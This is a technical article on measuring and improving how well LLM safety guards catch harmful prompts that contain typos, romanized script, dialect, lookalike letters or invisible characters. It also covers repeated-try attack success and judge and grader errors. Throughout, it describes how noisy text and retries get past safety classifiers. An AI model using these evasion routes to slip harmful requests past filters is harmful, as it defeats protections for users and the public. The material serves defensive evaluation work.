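In the English typo test by Bassani and Sanchez, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of clean harmful prompts and 8% of those with mixed typos. The expected miss rate for a mix of clean and noisy prompts is the average of these two rates, weighted by each kind's share of the prompts. If 9% of harmful prompts are noisy, a low estimate from the prevalence studies, the expected miss rate is 0.91 × 1% + 0.09 × 8% = 1.6%. If 40% are noisy, it is 3.8%. Testing the same guard only on clean prompts would therefore understate its miss rate by 0.6 points in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

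The 8% miss rate on noisy prompts is also uncertain. If the true rate is between 4% and 15%, the expected overall miss rate is between 1.3% and 2.3% when 9% of prompts are noisy, and between 2.2% and 6.6% when 40% are. Where noise is common, testing a larger number of noisy prompts may therefore improve the estimate more than counting them more carefully.

Each prompt has to belong to exactly one group. Romanized prompts with typos need their own group, because adding them to both the romanized group and the typo group would count them twice.

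The shares also have to describe harmful prompts, which may be more or less noisy than the rest of the traffic. Some people paste harmful prompts that someone else wrote carefully, and others misspell words on purpose. Counting noise only in the prompts that the guard flagged gives a biased answer, because the guard misses some of the noisy ones. PolyGuard, for example, missed 33% of harmful prompts in Bangla script and 60% of romanized ones. If half of all harmful prompts were romanized, romanized prompts would make up only 37% of the harmful prompts it flagged. A random sample of all traffic avoids this bias, but people may have to read many messages to find enough harmful ones.

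### People who keep trying

The traffic estimate assumes that each person sends a request once. The worst-case figure applies to someone who retries, and for Llama Guard 3 8B it was 20% with five kinds of typo. Suppose one in ten harmful requests comes from a person who tries all five, and 9% of the other requests are noisy, so that 1.6% of those others get through. Then about 3.5% of all harmful requests get through (0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 20%), and more than half of these come from people who retry.

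It is tempting to calculate the worst case for *n* tries from the ordinary miss rate, *p*, as in the earlier example of five misspellings:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This holds only if the tries are independent and all have the same *p*. For the five kinds of typo, the formula predicted about 39%, nearly twice the measured 20%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this kind of gap can arise. The formula can be correct for each prompt and still be wrong for the average, because some prompts are much easier to get past a model than others.

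Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful prompts on a single try can differ over repeated tries. If a guard has an independent 10% chance of missing any prompt on each try, 41% of prompts will get past it at least once in five tries. If it always misses the same 10% of prompts and catches the rest, only 10% will get past it. Real guards fall between these extremes.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by assuming that each prompt's *p* comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance that all *n* tries fail is then

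β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values used in a simulation, 9% of prompts succeed on the first try, 29% within five tries and about 74% within 100. The simple formula, starting from the same 9%, gives 38% within five tries and nearly 100% within 100.

Tests of Claude Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads, show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the success rate slightly for ten attempts and greatly for 100.

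Single-try results don't reliably rank attack methods. Feng and colleagues compared two methods on the same model, and the one that was weaker on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth. An evaluator who wants a worst-case figure should therefore measure it if possible, and state how many versions of each prompt were used.

### Testing whether the difference is real

A difference between raw and cleaned scores can arise by chance. To test for this, an evaluator needs the guard's labels for both prompts in each pair, as well as the two totals. In the invented example, the 800 pairs might divide like this.

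| | Caught when cleaned | Missed when cleaned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught when raw | 726 | 10 |
| Missed when raw | 34 | 30 |

In 756 pairs, the guard gave both versions the same label, so those pairs don't show which version is harder. The evidence comes from the 44 pairs with different labels, called discordant pairs, which split 34 to 10. If cleaning made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. Under that assumption, McNemar's test gives a probability of about 0.04% for a split at least this uneven, so chance is a poor explanation.

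Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Rewriting accounts for 3 points of the change. The margin of error is about 1.6 points when calculated from the pairs, but would be 2.4 points if the raw and cleaned prompts were treated as unrelated samples. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that the paired method typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

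Published totals are sometimes enough to tell whether a difference is statistically significant, even without the results for each pair. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1 of the 100 clean prompts and 8 of the versions with mixed typos. If it missed both versions of that one prompt, the discordant pairs split 7 to 0. If it caught the typo version, they split 8 to 1. The exact McNemar test gives *p* = 0.016 for the first split and 0.039 for the second, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

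ShieldGemma 9B had a larger increase, from 28 misses to 40, but these totals don't show how strong the evidence is. The discordant pairs could split 12 to 0, which would be very strong evidence, or 40 to 28, which would be weak evidence (*p* ≈ 0.18). Publishing the number of discordant pairs in each direction would have resolved this.

The net difference can also be small when many decisions change. In the experiment by David and colleagues, typos changed 27 decisions, 15 in one direction and 12 in the other. That split is compatible with chance, so it isn't evidence that typos make the model less safe overall.

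*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes the exact version of McNemar's test as overly cautious and recommends the mid-*p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 5 to 0, the exact test gives *p* = 0.063 and mid-*p* gives 0.031. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses mid-*p* for small paired tests with yes-or-no results.

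Choosing whichever version of a statistical test gives a significant result would defeat the purpose of the test. Kotawala describes two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. One version of the test gives *p* = 0.049 and another gives 0.054. The evidence is almost the same, and the benchmark has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

### What 100 prompts can detect

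The number of prompts required depends on how often the two versions get different labels. If *d* is the share of discordant pairs and δ is the true difference between the miss rates, a standard formula that Kotawala uses gives the number of pairs needed as

*N* ≈ 7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ²

With that many pairs, the test will detect the difference about 80% of the time. The table gives the smallest difference that a test of each size can detect at that rate, calculated from the formula.

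| Pairs | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | None | 8.5 points | 12.1 points |
| 500 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

(The formula relies on an approximation that is rough for 100 pairs, where the exact test needs a slightly larger difference.)

One hundred prompts are enough to detect a jump in miss rate like MD-Judge's, from 3% to 25%, but not to show that cleaning leaves a guard's score unchanged. Even with six discordant pairs, the exact test can give a significant result only if all six go the same way. Bassani and Sanchez similarly say their own 100 prompts have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a poor result reveals a weakness but a good one doesn't guarantee that the guard will do as well on subtler prompts.

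*SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents respect limits on what they may do, has just 45 paired scenarios. It reports the smallest imbalance that would be significant for each possible number of discordant pairs. Readers can then tell whether "no significant difference" means the effect is small or the test was too weak to detect it.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating confidence intervals with the usual method based on the bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that method with fewer than a few hundred prompts, and the objection is convincing for guards that rarely miss. If a guard misses 1 of 100 prompts, the usual method gives a range of about −1% to 3%, but a miss rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 0.2% to 5.4%. If the guard misses none, the usual method gives a margin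 of zero, even though 100 prompts can't prove that a guard never misses.

### Several versions of one request

Many paired sets contain more than two versions of each request, such as one with typos, one romanized and one in dialect. A guard's failures cluster on certain requests, so the results for different versions of the same request aren't independent. If the results for any two versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5, 500 prompts made from 100 requests in five versions each provide about as much information as 167 independent prompts.

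Miller measured how grouping related questions changes the standard error, which determines the margin of error. On a set of 250 mathematics questions, each translated into several languages for a total of 2,500, the standard error was 0.86 points when he treated all the questions as unrelated and 1.62 points when he grouped the translations of each question. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

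One way to get a correct margin is to resample by source prompt. A program draws 800 requests at random from the original 800, allowing repeats, and includes every version of each. It then calculates inflation for that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for this reason. If some users contributed many prompts, the program should draw users instead. Resampling is still unreliable for very small sets, because intervals made this way also performed poorly in the comparisons in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

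A chat model adds another source of chance, because it can answer the same prompt differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, that would mean running the cleaned prompts twice and calculating the "inflation" between the two runs. Any difference comes from chance, so an effect of cleaning has to be clearly larger than that. Miller recommends having the model answer each question several times and averaging the results. In his example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half.

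### Both error rates at one threshold

For guards that score prompts, inflation depends on the flagging threshold, because changing it trades misses for false alarms. This is another invented guard.

| Prompts and threshold | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaned, threshold 0.5 | 5% | 2% |
| Raw, threshold 0.5 | 5% | 12% |
| Raw, threshold raised to 0.8 | 14% | 2% |

At the original threshold, inflation is zero and the raw prompts add only false alarms. Raising the threshold until false alarms return to 2% makes the guard miss more harmful prompts, and inflation rises to 9 points. The result at the raised threshold shows how much worse the guard separates harmful from harmless prompts when they are raw. The result at the original threshold shows what users will experience if the operator chose the threshold on cleaned prompts and never changed it. An evaluator comparing versions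 of a test set should normally keep the threshold fixed and report the miss and false-alarm rates for both versions.

Reporting only misses can leave out most of a guard's errors. On altered and unaltered Russian text, the guard built by Oblakov and colleagues made 971 errors, and 607 of them were false alarms.

False alarms also affect many more people, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, and 9% of each kind are noisy. If the guard's miss rate is 7 points higher on noisy prompts and its false alarm rate is 10 points higher, noise will make it miss about 6 more harmful prompts and block about 9,000 more harmless ones. The six misses may still matter more if those requests are dangerous enough, but an evaluator needs both numbers to judge that.

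### Failure to understand, counted as safety

Everything so far assumes that the results are labeled correctly. Mistakes in labeling a chat model's replies can make the model look robust to noise when it isn't.

*AfriGuard*, a set of safe and unsafe prompts in ten African languages with English versions, calls one such mistake "incidental non-assistance". The reply gives no harmful help, but only because it is incoherent, irrelevant, incomplete or in the wrong language. An attack success rate counts such a reply as safe, which probably happened with many of Command A+'s replies to romanized Bangla.

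To tell such replies from genuine refusals, *AfriGuard* used GPT-5.6 Sol to grade how well each reply handled the risk and how good its language was. The table shows four of the ten models, with scores out of 100.

| Chat model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
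| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B wrote so poorly in the African languages that many of its replies could not have helped anyone. It could have scored as safe on a test that checked only for harmful help, but under this grading its safety score in those languages was less than half its English score. Human reviewers in three languages agreed with 87% to 96% of the judge's labels, but they were shown each label and asked whether they agreed, which probably produces more agreement than labeling from scratch.

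The same problem can arise with raw and cleaned prompts in one language. These invented results are for 200 harmful requests.

| Reply | Cleaned prompts | Raw prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe help | 20 | 12 |
| Proper refusal | 175 | 108 |
| Neither | 5 | 80 |

Attack success is 10% on the cleaned prompts and 6% on the raw ones, but the difference may come from the model misunderstanding noisy prompts rather than behaving more safely. If it misunderstood the prompts in the last row, it gave unsafe help on 10% of the prompts it understood in each version. Reporting "neither" as a separate outcome makes this possibility visible. Harmless controls with the same noise provide a second check, because a model that can't answer those probably didn't understand the harmful ones either.

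### Judges that misread or refuse the text

A judge that catches fewer unsafe replies when they are written in an unfamiliar way will also make a model look safer. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 30% of both cleaned and raw prompts, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies in each case. If the judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies to cleaned prompts but only 60% of those to raw prompts, the measured attack success rates will be 30.5% and 21.5%, a 9-point difference that comes entirely from the judge.

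Judges vary this much between languages. In *TukaBench* (2026), a test of chat models in African languages, automated judges agreed with people on 80% of replies in Swahili but on less than 60% in Yorùbá and Igbo. One of the judges tested for SalamahBench caught fewer than 7% of unsafe replies in Arabic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that a text's style can also affect how consistently a judge labels it.

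Style matters because users' wording can change how a model answers, as when the newspaper-style Bangla prompts drew news reports. In a test reported in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote replies in other styles. A storytelling style made some judges more likely to accept unsafe replies, while bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy. The changes had almost no effect on human judgments.

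The effect can be small, and it depends on the judge. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) left each reply intact and added text that changed only its tone. This reversed 2.1% of the correct verdicts by GPT-4o mini and 1.7% of those by Llama Guard 4, but at most 0.6% for the other language-model judges. They also gave most of the judges the same text several times. DeepSeek's judge contradicted itself on 4.8% of replies, a higher rate than any style change produced, so its results can't be used to measure the effect of style. An inflation of 1 or 2 points in attack success could therefore come from the judge alone.

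Judges can also flag safe replies as unsafe. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese replies, the median judge flagged 32% of the safe replies to tasks that disguise a request by inserting or deleting text. Ordinary typos are milder, but a judge with this weakness would make a model look less safe on raw prompts than it is.

Some judge models fail to return a verdict on many unsafe prompts. *AfriGuard* tested three models as judges, and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed or was blocked on 5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 36% of those in African languages. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 63% and 71%, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave a verdict on nearly all of them. If a scoring program counts a missing verdict as "not unsafe", a true attack success rate of 30% would appear as about 28% in English and 19% in the African languages with Gemini as judge. The program should record missing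 verdicts separately and send those replies to another judge or a person.

The simplest protection is to have people label a random sample of replies to the raw prompts and another sample of replies to the cleaned ones. This gives the judge's error rates for each version, which can then be used to correct the scores:

corrected rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (share of unsafe replies caught − false alarm rate)

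In the invented example, the raw rate becomes (21.5% − 5%) / (60% − 5%) = 30%, which is the correct value. A single pooled sample wouldn't work because it would average out the difference between the versions.

### Graders that react to format

A 2026 coding test shows how a scoring program can make noise appear to improve performance. The experimenters added typos to programming tasks and gave the tasks to several Claude models. As the typo rate rose to 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9%, but the smaller Claude Haiku's rose by 22%.

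Typos raised Haiku's score on this benchmark because of the program that extracted its answers. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code for one task, and the program graded only the last. With more typos, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program graded the right code more often. When the experimenters counted every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing the extraction alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%. Typos did not seem to make Haiku work harder, since its answers became shorter as the typos increased. They also did not help Haiku on two other benchmarks, or help small models from other companies on this one.

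Safety scoring has similar weak points. *AfriGuard* tested one refusal detector that could process only 512 tokens, and it found few refusals in most of the African languages. The detector had not been trained specifically on those languages, so the length limit may be only part of the reason. But romanized text often takes more tokens than native script, so the same limit could cut off more of a raw prompt and its reply than of the cleaned version. A program that checks only the opening of each reply could also miss a refusal if the model first confirms what a badly typed prompt meant.

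Errors like these are easiest to find by reading the discordant pairs, where the raw and cleaned versions of a prompt got different results. The example with 800 pairs has only 44 discordant ones, which one person could read in an afternoon.

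## Correcting the input in the deployed system

If a live system normalizes every prompt before the guard reads it, the guard's score on cleaned prompts may be the right one to use. This is the strongest defense of clean test sets, but it holds only if the evaluator ran the live system's own normalizer on raw prompts and left the normalizer's mistakes in the test set.

The condition is easy to meet for mechanical edits. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a Kazakh safety test set, collapsed repeated spaces, standardized punctuation and unified character encoding. An operator can run the same three steps on live messages. But if people corrected a test set by hand, no program in the live system will make exactly the same corrections.

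Even spacing can affect a safety verdict. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe. As a control, they collapsed double spaces in the user's request and added one space at the end. This changed 4.5% of the verdicts from TS-Guard, a guard with 7.6 billion parameters.

An evaluator can check how much the normalizer's mistakes matter by running the guard on three versions of the same prompts. These results are invented.

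| Text the guard reads | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw prompts | 10% | 3% |
| Prompts corrected by the live system | 6% | 5% |
| Prompts corrected by hand | 4% | 2% |

The middle row describes the deployed system. Correction lowers its miss rate by 4 points but raises its false alarm rate by 2 points. A test on hand-corrected prompts would understate both error rates.

### Unicode normalization

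Unicode, the standard that assigns numeric codes to characters, can represent some characters in more than one way. The letter "é" can be a single code, or the code for "e" followed by a code for the accent. The two versions look the same on screen but can produce different tokens for a guard. NFC normalization converts both to the single code.

A stronger form, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, such as joined or full-width letters, with ordinary ones. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on text collections for language research, recommends NFKC but notes that it can destroy information. For instance, it turns 10⁵ into 105, so the original text is worth storing.

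Neither form merges lookalike letters from different alphabets, such as Latin "c" and Cyrillic "с". In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), text with lookalike letters got past a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, and NFKC left the rate unchanged. The researchers had to add a table that maps each lookalike to its Latin counterpart.

Such a table can work very well. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined one with the removal of invisible characters, also to detect AI-written text. Without these steps, a detector trained on normalized text caught 11% of machine-written texts with lookalike letters and 1% of those with invisible characters. With them, it caught 97% of each, at the same false alarm rate of 1%. The steps made little difference to detection under the other ten kinds of alteration. *NormDetect* (2026) similarly found that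 normalizing characters did not help a detector with misspellings, alternative spellings or paraphrases.

Both studies used English, and steps that are harmless in English can damage other languages. Mady and colleagues' program also strips accents, which would turn the Turkish "öldü" ("died") into "oldu" ("happened"). Persian spelling uses some of the invisible characters that the program deletes. A lookalike table applied to ordinary Russian would fill the text with Latin letters, so applying one only to words that mix alphabets is safer.

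### Spelling correction

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simple spelling corrector that flags a word as misspelled if it is rare or if the tokenizer breaks it into unusual fragments. The corrector then replaces each flagged word with the most common word in its vocabulary that is at most two edits away, where an edit adds, drops or changes a letter.

This corrector restored 67% of the misspelled words. If errors are independent, it would fully repair only about 30% of prompts with three misspelled words (0.67³). The step that flags words also had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%. The researchers also ran their correction methods on clean text, the simplest way to measure the damage a corrector does.

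A corrector is most likely to do damage when a correct word is missing from its vocabulary. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on robots that follow written commands, gives the example of "put the pan on the tray", which becomes "put the pen on the tray" if the vocabulary lacks "pan". Similarly, a corrector could change the name "Jai" to "jail", or the Scots word "bairn" ("child") to "barn".

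#### One harmless prompt, from the user to the guard

Suppose a parent asks how to hide vegetables in a dosa, an Indian pancake, so that a child will eat them. The corrector's vocabulary doesn't include "dosa", so it substitutes the closest word it has. The guard blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5, and the scores in this example are invented.

| Stage | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The user types | how do i hide somthing green in a dosa so my son wont notice |
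| Unicode normalization | No change |
| Spelling correction | how do i hide something green in a dose so my son won't notice |
| Guard reads the corrected prompt | Score 0.71, blocked |

The corrector fixed "somthing" and "wont", but it also turned a cooking question into what looks like a plan to drug a child. The guard's verdict is reasonable for the text it received. The same guard might have scored the raw prompt 0.12 and let it through.

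An editor who corrected this prompt by hand would have kept "dosa", so a hand-cleaned test set would count the guard as right. Adding "dosa" to the vocabulary fixes this case, but a general vocabulary will lack many other dishes, names and dialect words. The resulting false alarms will mostly affect people who use those words.

### Converting Latin letters back to native script

Converting romanized prompts to their native script could prevent many misses. In the Bangla experiment by Kabir and colleagues, romanizing unsafe prompts raised the language models' average miss rate from 47% to 63%. How much of that increase an operator can reverse depends on the converter's accuracy.

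*LipiMix* (Sapkota, Giri et al., 2026) presents a converter for the mixture of romanized Nepali and English that people write on social media. It works in four steps, shown here on part of an example from the paper, "kasto cha sathe aile all good xau".

1. Fixed rules tidy the text and standardize common spellings, so "xau" becomes "chhau".
2. A dictionary of 92,762 variant spellings replaces each known variant with one of 15,651 base words. It changes "sathe" to "saathi" ("friend").
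3. A language model that reads individual bytes instead of tokens converts everything to Devanagari, including "all good".
4. An optional last step finds the English words and puts them back in Latin letters.

On 500 real comments, 21.85% of the words and 5.96% of the characters came out wrong. The next-best tool, NepaliXlit, got 43.7% of the words wrong, and Google's transliteration tool got 60.9% wrong. Even at the 21.85% rate, fewer than 10% of ten-word comments would come out entirely correct if word errors were independent.

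Many of the errors are small. Ten native speakers rated the conversions 4.61 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and a reader can often ignore a wrong vowel sign. The same error may still affect a guard, because it can change the tokens.

Other errors change the meaning. In Nepali, "kala" can mean "art" or "black", and "bal" can mean "strength" or "hair". The converter also does poorly on English loanwords, and its fixed dictionary lacks new slang. Sapkota and colleagues didn't test a guard on the converted text, but they recommend human review when the output is used for moderation, because conversion errors could lead to wrong decisions.

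Converting romanized text back to its original script by fixed rules alone can be worse than leaving it romanized. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) scored language models' English translations of Bangla sentences from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.1 on text in Bangla script and 57.8 on romanized text. When a program converted the romanized text back to Bangla script by fixed rules, the score fell to 55.6, because the rules couldn't restore the distinctions that romanization had removed.

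Conversion worked better in the WhatsApp health study, where putting real messages into native script closed nearly all of the accuracy gap. These conflicting results are a reason to test a converter on the guard's own traffic, including harmless messages, before deploying it.

### Translation and paraphrase

A language model can correct typos, script and dialect in one step by rewriting or translating the whole message. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) translates every non-English prompt into English before checking it, which suits guards that work best in English. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety service that caught 88.6% of harmful text in English and at least that share in Ukrainian and in mixed Ukrainian and Russian, so translation could hardly reduce its misses. Translation might reduce its false alarm rate, which was 4.3% on original Ukrainian text and 1.3% on English, although the difference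 could be due to chance.

Translation is least reliable for messages furthest from the standard language, which need it most. Jawad and colleagues found that models completely mistranslated 27.4% of the sentences whose vocabulary differed most from standard Bangla, compared with 13.4% of those that differed least. They also had models rewrite dialect in standard Bangla. Gemini 3 Flash's rewrites scored 71.4 out of 100 for similarity to a human version, compared with 39.7 for the unchanged dialect.

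A rewrite can change a guard's verdict even if it keeps the meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measured how often paraphrasing flipped a guard's confident verdicts. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the flip rate was 50% for "unsafe" verdicts and 0.25% for "safe" ones. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the rates were 60% and 0.06%. If a rewriting step in a live system had the same effect, the guard would miss prompts it would otherwise have caught. Language models also tend to soften what they paraphrase, which would add to the misses.

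#### Letting the chat model do the conversion

The chat model can also rewrite the prompt itself, without a separate program. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave five open models harmful requests in three kinds of altered text, asked them to rewrite the requests in standard script, and then sent each model its own version. Refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and text type.

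The gains were larger when the models converted the text accurately. Gemma 3 4B refused 34% of Hindi requests written in a fixed Latin spelling, and 86% after converting them itself. On the chat spelling of Arabic, which has no fixed rules, three models gained only 6 to 10 points. When a model converted a harmful word into a harmless one, it answered the harmless request, so the mistake rarely produced dangerous help. Each test used only 50 requests. All were harmful, so the tests didn't measure whether the extra step also makes models refuse ordinary questions.

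#### Delay and cost

Unicode normalization takes almost no time and a dictionary lookup is also fast, but rewriting a prompt with a language model is much slower. According to *Opir* (2026), the smallest guards can check a text of moderate length in under 10 milliseconds. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second would need half a second to rewrite a 50-token prompt, at least 50 times as long as the guard takes.

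The operator would also pay to rewrite every message, although nearly all are harmless. Rewriting only messages that seem to be romanized or in another language saves most of the cost, but the program that selects them may miss short or mixed messages.

### When the guard and the chat model read different text

Many designs give the corrected text only to the guard and send the original to the chat model, so the user gets an answer to the question they asked. But the corrector may remove the one word that reveals the harm. The guard then approves the corrected text, and the chat model receives the harmful original.

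Bin Safi's method closes this gap by sending the corrected text to both models. But some users then get an answer to a question they didn't ask. If the guard had let the "dose" prompt through, the parent would have received an answer about medicine.

The operator can also run the guard twice, once on each version. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the raw and normalized text together, logging what the normalizer changed, and raising an alert if it removed hidden characters. The operator still needs a rule for when the two verdicts differ. Given the error rates in the first table, the possible results are as follows.

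| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block if either version looks unsafe | At most 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Block only if both versions look unsafe | 10% to 16% | At most 3% |

Each system's place within these ranges depends on how often the guard makes the same mistake on both versions. The second rule would let the dosa question through, but it would also miss more harmful prompts than a guard with no corrector.

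A mismatch can also arise within the text a guard reads. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the user's request but left the record of the agent's work in English. This changed up to 12.1% of a guard's verdicts. With requests in Amharic, Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer unsafe actions, while Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5.0 points more safe ones.

For some guards, the extra changes were more common where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, possibly because the guard was reacting to the mismatch between the request and the notes. Translating a user's Turkish request into English while leaving the rest of the conversation in Turkish might cause the same problem. Demirkiran and Ernstberger mention translating the input before it reaches the guard as a possible remedy but did not test it.

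### Correcting the input or training the guard

The most direct evidence on correcting a safety guard's input comes from Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*. They built a Polish guard with 124 million parameters and a program that reverses several kinds of alteration before the text reaches the guard. The guard was trained on some of these alterations but not others. It scored a macro F1 of 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

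| Alteration | Included in training | Macro F1, uncorrected | Macro F1, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing accents | Yes | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Lookalike letters | Yes | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Digits in place of letters | Yes | 0.415 | 0.471 |
| Inserted spaces | No | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated letters | No | 0.296 | 0.476 |

Across the five alterations and a combined one, correction cut the share of changed verdicts from 8.7% to 3.0%. It helped most with alterations the guard had not been trained on, although the alterations also differ in severity. The program deliberately left missing accents alone, because restoring them involves guessing and the guard already performed well without them.

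Górski and colleagues point out that their program reverses alterations they generated themselves, so it will probably work less well on what people actually type. All 520 test prompts were harmful, so the experiment can't show whether correction causes false alarms.

Mady and colleagues compared correction and training more systematically, though for detecting AI-written text. They trained one detector on raw text and another on normalized text, then tested each with and without normalizing its input. The table gives the share of AI-written texts caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

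| Training text | Raw text in service | Normalized text in service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| Normalized | 79.5% | 94.5% |

Normalizing the training text hurt the detector because it turned altered examples into copies of the originals, which the researchers then removed as duplicates, so the detector never learned to handle altered text. A developer who tested only on normalized text would see scores of 96.6% and 94.5% and might consider the two detectors almost equal, but without the normalization step one of them falls to 79.5%. That gap is large enough to take seriously, but the smaller ones may be chance, because three training runs of a single design differed by up to 10.7 points.

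Correcting the input is preferable when a program can undo the change without guessing, as with duplicate encodings or invisible characters in English text. It is also often the only option for an operator who uses a commercial guard they can't retrain.

Training the guard is better than correcting its input when the right correction depends on context, as with romanized text, dialect, slang and many misspellings. A trained guard receives the user's original words and can use the rest of the sentence to interpret an unfamiliar one, while a corrector that picks the wrong word removes the original before the guard processes the prompt. Training also adds no delay. However, it needs labeled examples of each kind of noise, both harmful and harmless, and it often doesn't help with other kinds.

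Some guards have very little to gain from a spelling corrector. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, typos in 8% of the eligible English words changed at most 1.1 percentage points more verdicts than the spacing control did. A corrector could also introduce new errors by changing words that were already correct.
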